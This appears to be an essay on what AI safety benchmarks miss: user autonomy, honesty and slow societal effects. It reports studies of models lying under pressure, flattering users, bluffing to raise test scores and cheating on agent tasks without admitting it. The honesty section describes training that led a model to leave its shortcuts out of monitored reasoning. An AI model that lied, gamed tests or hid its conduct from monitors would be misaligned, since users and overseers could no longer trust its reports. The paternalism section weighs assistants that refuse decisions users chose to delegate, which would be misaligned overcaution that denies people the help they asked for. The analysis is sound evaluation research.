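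The study shows that a company learns little from running another benchmark much like HarmBench, and suggests that it can shorten the ones it already runs. When the researchers chose each question based on the model's previous answers, about ten questions were enough to estimate a model's score on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench or OR-Bench-Hard fairly well, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. These short tests are no better than the full benchmarks at predicting how a model will behave in real use, but they would leave a review team much more time for concerns that have no benchmark.

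## Personal autonomy

Few safety benchmarks test whether people who rely on an AI assistant still make up their own minds. Philosophers discuss this concern as one of personal autonomy, a person's capacity to form and act on their own judgements and values. Rismani and colleagues found that computing researchers had mostly neglected autonomy, among other principles. Since then, teams at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several universities have tried to measure it or something close to it.

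### Options, manipulation and judgement

Being autonomous means governing oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), accounts of autonomy usually require a person to be competent at things like reasoning and self-control, and to act on desires and values that are in some sense her own.

Autonomy is different from having many options. A woman who can choose from 200 pension funds has more options than one who can choose from three, but she doesn't necessarily have more control over her decision. A prisoner has very few options and can still decide for himself what to believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that governing oneself doesn't guarantee a greater range of options.

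Freedom from manipulation isn't enough for autonomy either. Suppose the woman's assistant explains the funds honestly and recommends one, and she accepts without thinking about it, as she accepts everything it recommends. Nobody has manipulated her, but she hasn't exercised her own judgement.

Philosophers usually distinguish manipulation from rational persuasion and coercion. Suppose a man wants to cancel his subscription to a companion chatbot. The chatbot could persuade him to stay by showing him that he uses it every day and that its rivals cost more, manipulate him by making him feel guilty for abandoning it, or coerce him by threatening to publish his messages. Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in politics*, treats all three as forms of power and says that telling them apart is important and difficult.

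*The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) observes that people usually notice guilt trips and nagging, which most of us would still call manipulative. A reviewer who looked only for hidden influence, which is how one influential definition describes manipulation, would miss a chatbot's guilt trips.

Influence can also be hard to avoid. More patients may agree to an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die, and a chatbot has to put one figure first. According to the encyclopedia, choosing the more persuasive figure can still be manipulative. In its analogy, passengers on a crowded train can't help bumping into one another, but this doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps a rival for a job out of the door. Frontier labs disagree about whether to track such influence as a severe danger. Google DeepMind has a threshold for harmful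 manipulation, while OpenAI has dropped persuasion from its list.

### Model autonomy

In system cards, "autonomy" usually means a model's ability to work without supervision. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes it as operating without human intervention or guidance. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (2026), a judge model scores assistants for autonomy from 1 to 5 and gives lower scores if users have to steer them unnecessarily. An assistant with a high score suits someone who wants a spreadsheet finished, but the score doesn't show whether she still makes the decisions that matter to her.

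Both kinds of autonomy are involved when an agent decides whether to ask before acting. If a user tells it to clean up generated files in her Downloads folder, it can reasonably move a thumbnail to the Trash, where she can recover it for 30 days. Permanently deleting the thumbnail without asking would be harder to justify. *DelegationBench* (2026) tests agents on pairs of scenarios that differ in one such feature. The researchers wrote a simple keyword rule after seeing the benchmark, and it agreed with human annotators more often than eight of ten models did. Yet the rule changed its decision in only 9 of the 48 pairs in which an important feature changed. This suggests that an agent could score well on agreement with people while mostly ignoring the features that make a decision the user's to make.

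### Why harm tests miss it

Suppose a man asks a chatbot how to word a difficult message to his sister. The answer is kind and sensible, and he is glad he asked. He starts asking about other messages, then about whether to see certain friends, and after eight months he feels unable to answer anyone without help. An evaluator checking each reply for the AILuminate hazards would pass all of them.

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*, call behaviour compositional when each response looks benign and only the repetition is a concern. Other behaviour appears only after several exchanges, so a test of the opening reply can't find it. They also point out that classifying a reply as friendly doesn't show whether it made anyone dependent, which researchers can learn only by studying the person.

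Asking users whether they are satisfied doesn't solve the problem, because people whose judgement is weakening may be more pleased with an assistant that spares them the effort of judging for themselves. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites earlier findings that people trust and prefer sycophantic answers even when those answers affect their judgements or decisions.

### A willing delegator

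Nora, who runs a busy veterinary practice, is tired of making choices. She tries an AI assistant for a few months, compares its decisions with her own and finds them just as good. She tells it what matters to her, then lets it choose her meals, clothes and holidays, manage her savings and write most of her replies to friends. Nobody pushed her into this, she can stop whenever she likes, and she is happy. Has she lost anything?

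On procedural accounts, autonomy depends on how a person reaches her decision. Nora is still autonomous on these accounts, because she reflected on her own values and nobody manipulated her. If we denied that she was autonomous, we would be reserving the word for ways of life we approve of. Monks also hand over most of their daily decisions. Nora may even govern her life better than before, if she spends the time she saves on the decisions she cares about most.

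On substantive accounts, a person whose choices depend on someone else's authority isn't autonomous, however freely she accepted it. Defenders of these accounts point to people who accept oppressive lives after real reflection. A procedural account would have to call these people autonomous. The comparison with Nora is imperfect because her assistant doesn't oppress her, but defenders could still say that she gave up most of her autonomy through a single autonomous choice.

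The procedural account seems right about the day Nora delegates but becomes less convincing as the years pass, because it relies on her continuing approval. After five years she may not know what she would choose by herself, and the assistant's choices may have partly shaped her tastes. Philosophers raise a similar problem for theories that base autonomy on a person's approval of her own desires, since whatever shaped the desires may have shaped the approval too.

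Whether Nora loses anything depends on whether she could still notice that the assistant had misjudged her and go back to making her own decisions. One could test this by asking her to plan a holiday alone, or by seeing whether she objects when the assistant goes against what she told it. One conversation with her, or the fact that she is satisfied, would not be enough to tell.

### HumanAgencyBench

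In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) tried to score how well assistants support human agency, which they define as people's capacity to deliberately shape their future through their own actions. They chose six behaviours: asking clarifying questions, avoiding value manipulation, correcting misinformation, leaving important decisions to the user, encouraging learning, and maintaining social boundaries, for example by declining to become someone's boyfriend.

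A language model wrote messages from simulated users, and the researchers kept 500 for each behaviour. Another model scored the replies of 25 assistants, starting each reply at ten points and deducting some for each fault. For example, if a student asked for guidance on a statistics problem, not the answer, a reply that gave the complete solution lost seven points.

Average scores ranged from 24.2% for asking clarifying questions to 42.1% for avoiding value manipulation. Anthropic's models did best overall, but they did worst at avoiding value manipulation. The scores of three developers on two of the behaviours show how much a single number can hide:

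| Developer | Leaving important decisions to the user | Avoiding value manipulation | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 59.5% | 25.1% | 42.3% |
| Meta | 30.3% | 56.2% | 43.3% |
| xAI | 17.8% | 52.0% | 34.9% |

Anthropic's and Meta's models have almost the same average autonomy scores, but Meta's were more willing to tell a user whether to quit her job, while Anthropic's were more likely to steer her away from an unusual preference. A company that tracked only the average could make its assistant much pushier about people's values without lowering the score, if it also made the assistant more reluctant to tell them what to decide. Both behaviours also depend on how obedient an assistant is, because one that does whatever users ask will respect their unusual preferences but also make their decisions for them.

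The value tests may not measure manipulation very well. To avoid triggering the models' safety filters, Sturgeon and colleagues gave the simulated users odd values, such as a passion for palindromes, which the users had to weigh against ordinary benefits like money. An assistant scores badly if it steers the user towards the money. But an assistant that openly tells the user how much the palindrome will cost is persuading her rather than manipulating her, and it could still lose points. Anthropic's low score may therefore partly reflect its models' frankness about such costs.

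The benchmark also can't measure how assistants affect people, because each test is one message and one reply, and a simulated user has no judgement to weaken. At best, the score measures whether an assistant leaves room for someone to think. The researchers picked behaviours that a model could judge automatically, so ease of measurement shaped their definition of agency. They acknowledge this and warn developers not to treat the scores as targets.

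In a check against 468 people, the judge agreed with the average human score better than individual people agreed with one another (0.58 against 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is reassuring about the judge, but the 0.32 also shows how little people agree about what supports agency.

### Real conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led by Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations between real users and Claude, the company's assistant, from a week in December 2025. They count a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. They say they focused on this form of disempowerment because it was tractable. For privacy reasons, they could examine only single conversations.

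A transcript rarely reveals what someone really values, so the study mostly measures the *potential* for disempowerment. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, which would be 76,000 a day for a chatbot with 100 million daily conversations. In some cases Claude agreed with users who suspected that government agencies were persecuting them. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1% of those about software.

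The researchers also looked for signs that the damage had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they had taken actions that didn't fit their values. Some had sent messages that Claude wrote for them and then told Claude "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret a message don't always tell the chatbot.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when there were signs, often including regret, that users had acted against their values. People seem to rate an assistant lower for misleading them only after they notice.

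Companies often train assistants with a preference model, which predicts which answers people will prefer. Sharma and colleagues tested one on 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers from Claude. Picking the answer it scored highest from up to 32 options barely changed how often the answers were disempowering. The preference model was therefore less dangerous than the raw ratings suggest, but it did little to protect users.

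The study's definition is closer to personal autonomy than HumanAgencyBench's, because it depends on whether a person's judgements and actions reflect their own values. But its ratings don't always match the definition. Sharma and colleagues say that deferring to an assistant isn't disempowering in itself, yet on their scale, handing over many decisions in different parts of life counts as "severe" potential for disempowerment. Nora would get that rating even if every decision suited her. The rates therefore can't be read as the share of people who have lost their autonomy, because they can include people who have only delegated decisions.

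The definition also largely leaves out the slow weakening of judgement. It concerns what happens in a situation rather than a person's capacities, and it counts lost skills only if the person needs them to see the world accurately or act on their values. Skill loss across a whole profession is a separate problem. The study treats reliance as something that makes disempowerment more likely, and it can't track anyone across conversations.

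The model raters were also imperfect. More than 95% of Claude's ratings were within one level of a human's, but on a four-level scale that includes cases where one chose "moderate" and the other "severe". In the test of the preference model, the grader sometimes graded otherwise identical advice differently because one version added a phrase like "but you know best". A developer who trained against such a grader could end up with an assistant that constantly adds such phrases but is just as domineering.

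### Weeks of use

Researchers have to follow the same people over time to study how reliance builds up. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 people used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. Emotional dependence, which covers distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it, averaged only 1.45 on a scale of 1 to 5 after the first week.

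People who used the chatbot for longer each day were more dependent and lonelier at the end of the trial, and socialised less, even after the researchers controlled for participants' starting levels. But participants chose how long to talk, so dependence may have caused the heavy use. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so Fang and colleagues can't rule out that holidays or the season caused the slight overall fall in both loneliness and socialising.

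The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe et al., 2025), used software to classify more than three million real conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. Most people used ChatGPT in a fairly neutral or practical way, while a small number accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional exchanges. Changes in such a small group have little effect on an average score. If one user in a hundred went from 1 to 5 on the dependence scale and nobody else changed, the average would rise by 0.04.

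Fang and colleagues' paper is dated 25 March 2025, a month before OpenAI released the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI therefore had a way to measure emotional reliance but still left it out of its release process. Difficulty of measurement can't fully explain that omission, which counts against the simplest version of the narrowing claim.

A trial by researchers at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute gives better evidence about cause and effect. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) adjusted a model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned the versions to 2,028 British adults, who talked to them every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

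At first, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session, the gap had shrunk to four points. Yet the warm versions left people sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on average, and this difference grew over the month. Four weeks of use did not discernibly improve people's psychological or social health. Kirk and colleagues conclude that short-term ratings, which developers typically train on, overestimate how much people will like a warm assistant in the long run.

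None of this shows that anyone's judgement got worse. A person can miss a chatbot badly and still make up their own mind, or do whatever it recommends without feeling anything for it. Kirk's team also found that reliance was 2.7 points higher with the warm versions, but their measure includes acting on the chatbot's advice, which is sensible if the advice is good.

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind trial, included a task that comes closer to testing judgement. In the trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a chatbot on five consecutive days. For some, the chatbot had a memory of earlier conversations or a profile of the user. How competent and useful people found the chatbot, and how close they felt to it, depended more on repeated use than on this personal information. At the end, participants had to come up with other uses for a household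 object with the chatbot's help, and they believed that their bonus depended partly on giving plausible answers. The researchers counted how many of the chatbot's impossible suggestions each participant accepted, and someone very fond of the chatbot could still reject them all.

Trials like these are slow and expensive, so other researchers simulate the users. In *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) ran 48,540 simulated conversations with ten frontier models and scored them on 809 measures, some of which concern people's sense of agency. The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant tests and avoided the harmful behaviour in only 53.1%. In 83.3% of the cases reviewed by experts, most experts agreed with the automated judge. Each conversation had six turns, which is enough to show an assistant giving in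 under pressure but far too few to show a user forming a habit.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest combining trials with real people and tests of a system's behaviour. If the trials show that a certain behaviour makes users dependent, developers can test for it cheaply in every new version.

### Paternalism

Paternalism means interfering with what someone does or knows, against their will and for their own good. A company that scored its assistants on protecting autonomy could easily become paternalistic. HumanAgencyBench gives an assistant a higher score for declining to make a decision for a stressed user who has asked it to. If a company trained for that score, its assistant would keep handing back decisions that users had chosen to delegate, and a tired parent who wanted an answer would get questions. The company would be overriding the judgement of millions of adults about how independent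 to be.

This objection holds for some protections but not others. A rule against hiding relevant facts, as in the job-advice case, takes no choices away from the user, and neither does a rule against making people feel guilty for leaving. Refusing to pick Nora's holiday, however, does take a choice away from her. A company could therefore use tests for manipulation as gating measures, publish what it learns about reliance, and let users decide how much to delegate.

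The objection is also weaker when a person's ability to decide is already impaired. About one in 300 conversations in Anthropic's sample showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues think an assistant should put the user's immediate safety before her empowerment in such cases.

Measuring nothing doesn't make a company neutral either. If it trains an assistant on thumbs-up ratings, it is already influencing how much people rely on the assistant, again without asking them.

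Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants could occasionally check in with users. Nora's assistant could prompt her once a year to decide whether to carry on, and show her some of its decisions, including ones it now evaluates as wrong. This would interfere with her very little, but, as with Copilot Cowork's approval step, she could agree to everything without reading it.

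## Honesty

A yearly check on Nora's assistant would be worthless if the assistant chose which of its mistakes to show her. People depend on an assistant's honesty whenever they can't check its answers themselves. Companies have run tests labeled "honesty" or "truthfulness" for years, but many of these tests measure accuracy instead.

### Honesty and accuracy

A statement is accurate if it matches the facts, while a speaker is honest if she tries not to give people false beliefs. A teacher who unknowingly repeats an error from a textbook is still honest. An estate agent who says a flat is five minutes from the station, knowing that the station has closed, is dishonest even though the statement is accurate.

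Suppose a woman asks a travel company's assistant about a hotel for a swimming holiday. According to the company's records, the pool is closed all month and 40 of the last 50 guests complained about noise. The assistant could go wrong in several ways:

| Conduct | What the assistant does | Is anything it says false? |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Gives the wrong breakfast time because the hotel entered it wrongly | Yes |
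| Lying | Says the pool is open | Yes |
| Bluffing | Has no information about the beach but says it is 350 metres away | Probably |
| Misleading by selection | Quotes five guests who slept well | No |
| Failing to disclose | Books the room without mentioning the pool | No |
| Flattery | Calls her choice of hotel inspired | Hard to say |

A fact-checker would mark the assistant down for the breakfast time but pass the five quotations. He would also pass the bluff if the beach happened to be 350 metres away. He couldn't catch the flattery from one conversation, because he would need to know whether the assistant calls every customer's choice inspired. Leaving something out is dishonest only if the other person is relying on the speaker to mention it. The woman is relying on the assistant to tell her about the pool, but not about the colour of the curtains.

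### Whether a model can lie

*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard definition of lying as saying something one believes to be false, with the intention that someone else will accept it as true. Sceptics doubt that a language model believes or intends anything, so on their view a chatbot's false statement is not a lie.

Ren and colleagues reply that models hold beliefs in a meaningful sense, because a fact a model has learned affects many of its answers. A model that names Paris as the capital of France will also give directions to Paris when a traveller asks the way to the French capital. This kind of consistency is a large part of what we mean when we say that a person believes something. Consistency is weaker evidence of intention, since a model that writes a misleading press release may only be following instructions.

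Evaluators mostly work around the dispute. Ren and colleagues treat a model's answer to a neutral question as its belief if it answers related questions consistently. They write situations in which a false answer could plausibly deceive someone, without testing whether the model intends to deceive. Other evaluators read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, or ask it afterwards what it did.

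Ren's method uses consistency as a stand-in for belief, which is reasonable, but it would miss a lie told consistently. If a company trained its chatbot to deny a product defect in every context, the chatbot would give the same answer to neutral questions as it gave under pressure. The method would record a false belief and no lie, even though the customer would be just as badly misled and the company would have lied to her through its chatbot.

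### When guessing pays

The way a developer marks a model's answers can unintentionally encourage dishonesty. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Some errors are hard to avoid after the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. A model could learn in later training to say "I don't know", but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because that answer lowers its score on the usual tests.

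Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right can expect p points from guessing, which is always better than nothing. But suppose a wrong answer costs three points. The expected score for answering is then

p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3

The expected score for answering is above zero only if the model has more than a 75% chance of being right, so a less confident model does better to admit that it doesn't know.

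To see how much difference this makes, imagine two models that each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100 and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others:

| Model | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Score with no penalty | Score with a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guesses | 68 | 32 | 0 | 68 | −28 |
| Admits ignorance | 60 | 0 | 40 | 60 | 60 |

The two models know exactly the same things, but the usual scoring puts the bluffer eight points ahead.

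If a test deducts t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, guessing is worthwhile only when confidence is above t. For a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for 75%, but by its formula the penalty should be 3.) Kalai and colleagues want tests to state the threshold in the instructions so that a model can adjust its caution. They admit that the ideal penalty would reflect the real-life damage from a wrong answer, but this damage varies too much between uses for that to be practical.

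They also examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave partial credit, but its marking instructions suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair answer containing a hallucination. Four of the ten used a language model as the marker, which sometimes marks a bluff as correct.

A company can't fix this just by adding a good honesty test. Kalai and colleagues contrast bluffing with a model's habit of starting answers with "Certainly". One test could discourage that habit because dropping the word doesn't lower scores on other tests. But a model that stops bluffing may score higher on one honesty test and lower on nine other tests. So honesty can suffer even with an excellent measure of it, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom would predict when two kinds of work compete.

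This argument is about incentives and doesn't establish how much of the bluffing in real models comes from the marking. Penalties also have a drawback. With a penalty of three, a model that is 70% sure should not answer, though many users would prefer its best guess with a warning that it might be wrong. Kalai and colleagues accept that their scheme doesn't cover ways of expressing uncertainty other than "I don't know".

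Benchmarks seem to have changed little since. Two months later, *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reported that the vast majority still marked answers simply right or wrong, and named eight of the same benchmarks. A more encouraging sign came in September 2026, when Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 53 on a widely used index of model intelligence, 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes the gains to fewer hallucinations and better performance as an agent. Google therefore had something to gain in at least one prominent ranking from a model that made fewer things up. But Kalai and colleagues wanted the established benchmarks themselves to stop rewarding guesses.

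### The GPT-4o update

Users' ratings can also reward dishonesty, as OpenAI found with its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback, which made the model's answers "overly supportive but disingenuous".

In its longer account, OpenAI explains that in the last stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and the training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update included changes to the use of feedback, the model's memory of users, and the freshness of its data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory also made the sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence that it did so generally.

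Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. It then gave the model to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers they preferred, and how much they used the model. These results favoured release. But OpenAI had also used thumbs ratings to train the update, so if people reward flattery, the same bias affected both the training and the user trial.

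The expert testers had a better chance of noticing the sycophancy because they spend a lot of time talking to each new model, in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Nobody had explicitly told them to look for it, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style, which may have been the same problem. If OpenAI had asked them whether the model still disagreed with people who were wrong, they might have reported something more definite than a feeling that it was slightly off.

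OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday, 25 April, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI later said that people's use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice had not been a primary focus.

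Besides changes to its release process, OpenAI promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction, let some users try new versions early, publish each update's known limitations, and offer a choice of personalities. These are sensible changes, but a person can be satisfied with flattery for years, and someone who picks the most supportive personality may get more of it. A direct test would be to have one user praise a business plan and another criticise it, then check whether the model's verdict changes to match the user's. Ren and colleagues mention earlier tests of this kind, in which models changed their answers to suit different audiences.

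### Lying under pressure

MASK, the benchmark that Ren and colleagues built at the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests for lying more directly. It has 1,500 examples, of which they keep 500 private to detect models trained to do well on the public ones. Each example concerns a fact that people can verify, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. (It was 11.4%.)

The researchers ask the model about the fact three times in neutral terms, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. They also give it a prompt that pressures it to say something false. For the poverty rate, this might be a request to write a speech for a politician who wants to boast that poverty has almost disappeared. Another model extracts the claim from each reply, and a program compares the claims. If the reply under pressure contradicts the neutral answers, it counts as a lie. When the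 researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their labels matched the automated result 86.4% of the time.

Ten prominent models from early 2025 or earlier lied in 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) to 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples, with GPT-4o at 44.5%. The models often admitted having lied when the researchers asked them, so these weren't just confusions.

Ren and colleagues also compared 27 models by the computing power used to train them. Models trained with more computing power were much more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is a perfect match) but tended to be less honest (−0.60). A company that used accuracy as its measure of honesty would have reported steady progress while its models lied no less. This confusion does occur in practice. Ren and colleagues quote Anthropic describing its honesty tests in 2023 as checks on whether models were "providing accurate and factual information".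 They say that TruthfulQA, one of the eight safety benchmarks that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues included, also measures mostly accuracy.

MASK's single score covers different kinds of dishonesty. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure MASK puts on models. In one, a chatbot's operator privately gives it the facts and encourages it to tell users something else. In others, a user asks the model to continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or to write disinformation. The user who asks for disinformation knows it is false, so the model is helping him lie to others rather than lying to him. This is also wrong, but a company can't tell from the score whether its chatbot deceives its own users or is too obliging to dishonest ones. More capable models may do badly partly because they are better at following instructions.

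The honesty score also counts evasion as honest, because it is the share of examples in which the model did not lie, including those in which it dodged the question or had no consistent belief. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gets 73.4%, although no model in the main comparison plainly told the truth in more than 46% of cases. A model that lies in 20 cases out of 100, evades in 50 and tells the truth in 30 would score 80%. A model that lies in 25, evades in 5 and tells the truth in 70 would score only 75%, despite telling the truth more than twice as often.

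In an online discussion of *The MASK Benchmark*, one of the team defended not counting evasion as lying, arguing that a model that always evades tells no outright lies. That is reasonable for a measure of lying, but the same person acknowledged that the benchmark counts lies of omission as evasion, even though they manipulate what people believe. *The MASK Benchmark* also excludes opinions and disputed questions, so a model could praise every bad poem it was shown without lowering its score.

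Most published MASK scores are for models that companies have since replaced. *Replicating the MASK benchmark on the latest frontier models*, a preview of an attempt to repeat the study, notes that only a few newer frontier models came with MASK results.

### Unmentioned shortcuts

More recent tests of honesty often concern models that work as agents. An agent can take a shortcut that earns credit without doing the job, such as changing a program's tests instead of fixing the program. Developers call this reward hacking, and it raises a question of honesty when the agent doesn't tell anyone.

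In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute tested five frontier models for cheating on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Newer models may cheat less. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found OpenAI's and Anthropic's latest models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Even if a model rarely cheats, a company still needs to know how often it admits to cheating when it does.

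Developers often look for cheating in the reasoning a model writes while it works. Google analysed an existing small training run to estimate what happens when training also acts directly on this reasoning (*Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*, 2026, quoted in Cheng, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, 2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of words connected with hacking, fell by 61%. But of the shortcuts the model took, the share it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

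The model didn't take fewer shortcuts either. Features of its solutions associated with reward hacking became 26% more common during training. If shortcuts increased at the same rate, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half.

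Google compared this with a similar run that hid the reasoning from the training process, and the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning hacks in the first run. It is a clear example of Goodhart's law, though it comes from one small run that Google did not use for any released model.

When a model leaves a shortcut out of its reasoning, the omission is closer to a failure to disclose than to an ordinary lie. The reasoning isn't a statement to anyone, but the developer relies on it to find out what the model did. A developer whose training rewards or penalizes the reasoning can therefore teach the model to leave out its shortcuts, and so lose the best way of noticing them.

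### Testing for concealment

AI testing now covers some parts of honesty. MASK tests for lying, some scoring rules discourage bluffing, and OpenAI has said it is adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. The loss now comes mainly from substitution, because a good result on one of these measures can be mistaken for honesty in general. But testing still almost entirely omits failure to disclose and misleading people by selecting facts. Scale Labs' *MASK*, the benchmark's official page, warns that lying AI systems might conceal information from users, yet the benchmark doesn't count concealment as lying. The assistant that hid the pension in the job-advice case said nothing false, so it could have got a perfect score.

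Concealment is harder to test for than lying because someone has to decide what the assistant should have mentioned. An assistant with access to 2,000 emails can't usefully repeat them all, because the important facts would be buried among lunch invitations. But evaluators could write cases in which they already know which facts matter. For example, they could give an assistant a folder of emails that mention the user's pension, have a simulated user ask whether to resign, and check whether the answer mentions the pension. They could also deduct points for irrelevant details, so that an assistant couldn't pass by reciting everything.

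Evaluators could distinguish concealment from carelessness by comparing neutral and pressured answers, as MASK does. They would run each case twice, first with no reason to favour either decision, and then with an instruction from the assistant's operator to encourage people to change jobs. An assistant that regularly mentioned the pension in the first version but not in the second could hardly have omitted it through carelessness.

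## Slow and widespread effects on society

An assistant could mention the pension every time and still help make a whole profession worse at its job over ten years. Such effects are hard to test for before a release because they may take years to appear, be spread thinly over many people, be caused by several companies together, or depend on how institutions such as hospitals and schools respond. Weidinger and colleagues note that some emerge only once people use a system on a large scale, and may be too small to detect in individual users.

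### Four examples

People lose skills they stop practising. A doctor who relies on software to point out growths in the bowel may search less carefully when the software is off. Skills can also decline before any machine takes over the work. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that companies and individuals have less reason to invest in training for tasks they expect AI to do soon. For example, a student may give up on becoming a translator because they expect AI to do the work, even if they have never used a translation program.

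Writing and opinion can become more uniform because a few models edit text for very many people. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while keeping their meaning. The models still tended to push opinions in particular directions, for example towards gun control and against atheism. The researchers then modelled what happens when people on a network keep reading one another's edited posts.

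A simplified version of their model shows how a small bias can grow. Suppose everyone starts at 50 on a scale from 0 (against) to 100 (in favour), and the AI moves every post 5% of the way towards 80. A post at 50 comes out at 51.5. Each person then forms a new opinion, weighting her original view at 20% and the posts she reads at 80%. Everyone writes new posts from these slightly higher opinions, the AI edits them, and the cycle repeats. Opinions settle at 55, because a post at 55 comes out at 56.25, and 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 56.25 = 55. Someone who tested the editing tool on posts at 50 would find a bias of 1.5 points, less than a third of the eventual shift. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found amplification when they used data from real social networks, though these were still simulations, not records of people changing their minds.

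AI can concentrate power by letting leaders manage with fewer people. Leaders depend on officials and soldiers, who sometimes refuse orders, and on workers, who can strike. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government with AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would depend less on such people, and that companies can use their wealth from AI to influence laws and public opinion. Each step towards this concentration of power may look reasonable. A police force that buys software to sort its reports faster hasn't wronged anyone, and a test of the software would measure only how well it sorts.

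Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned that people could lose influence altogether, rather than lose it to other people, even if no AI system disobeys anyone. Economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they depend on people's work. In the United States, workers have received about 60% of GDP for over a century. If AI does the work better or more cheaply, companies that keep humans in charge lose out to those that don't. Workers then have less to spend, so companies have less reason to make what they want, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to respond to its citizens. The state could pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer needed their work or taxes.

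This argument describes pressures but doesn't show how strong they are. Voters might protect their position in law while they still have the power, although Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use their growing wealth to prevent this. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted technological progress.

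### Parfit's harmless torturers

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit invented a case about harms that many people cause together. As Julian Sanchez retells it, each of a thousand torturers turns a switch that puts a different victim in agony. In a second version, each torturer's dial raises the current for all thousand victims by an amount too small for any of them to feel. Together the torturers inflict the same pain, but each can now say that he made no noticeable difference to anyone. Parfit concluded that they act just as wrongly as in the first version, because people should consider what they do with others as well as what they do alone.

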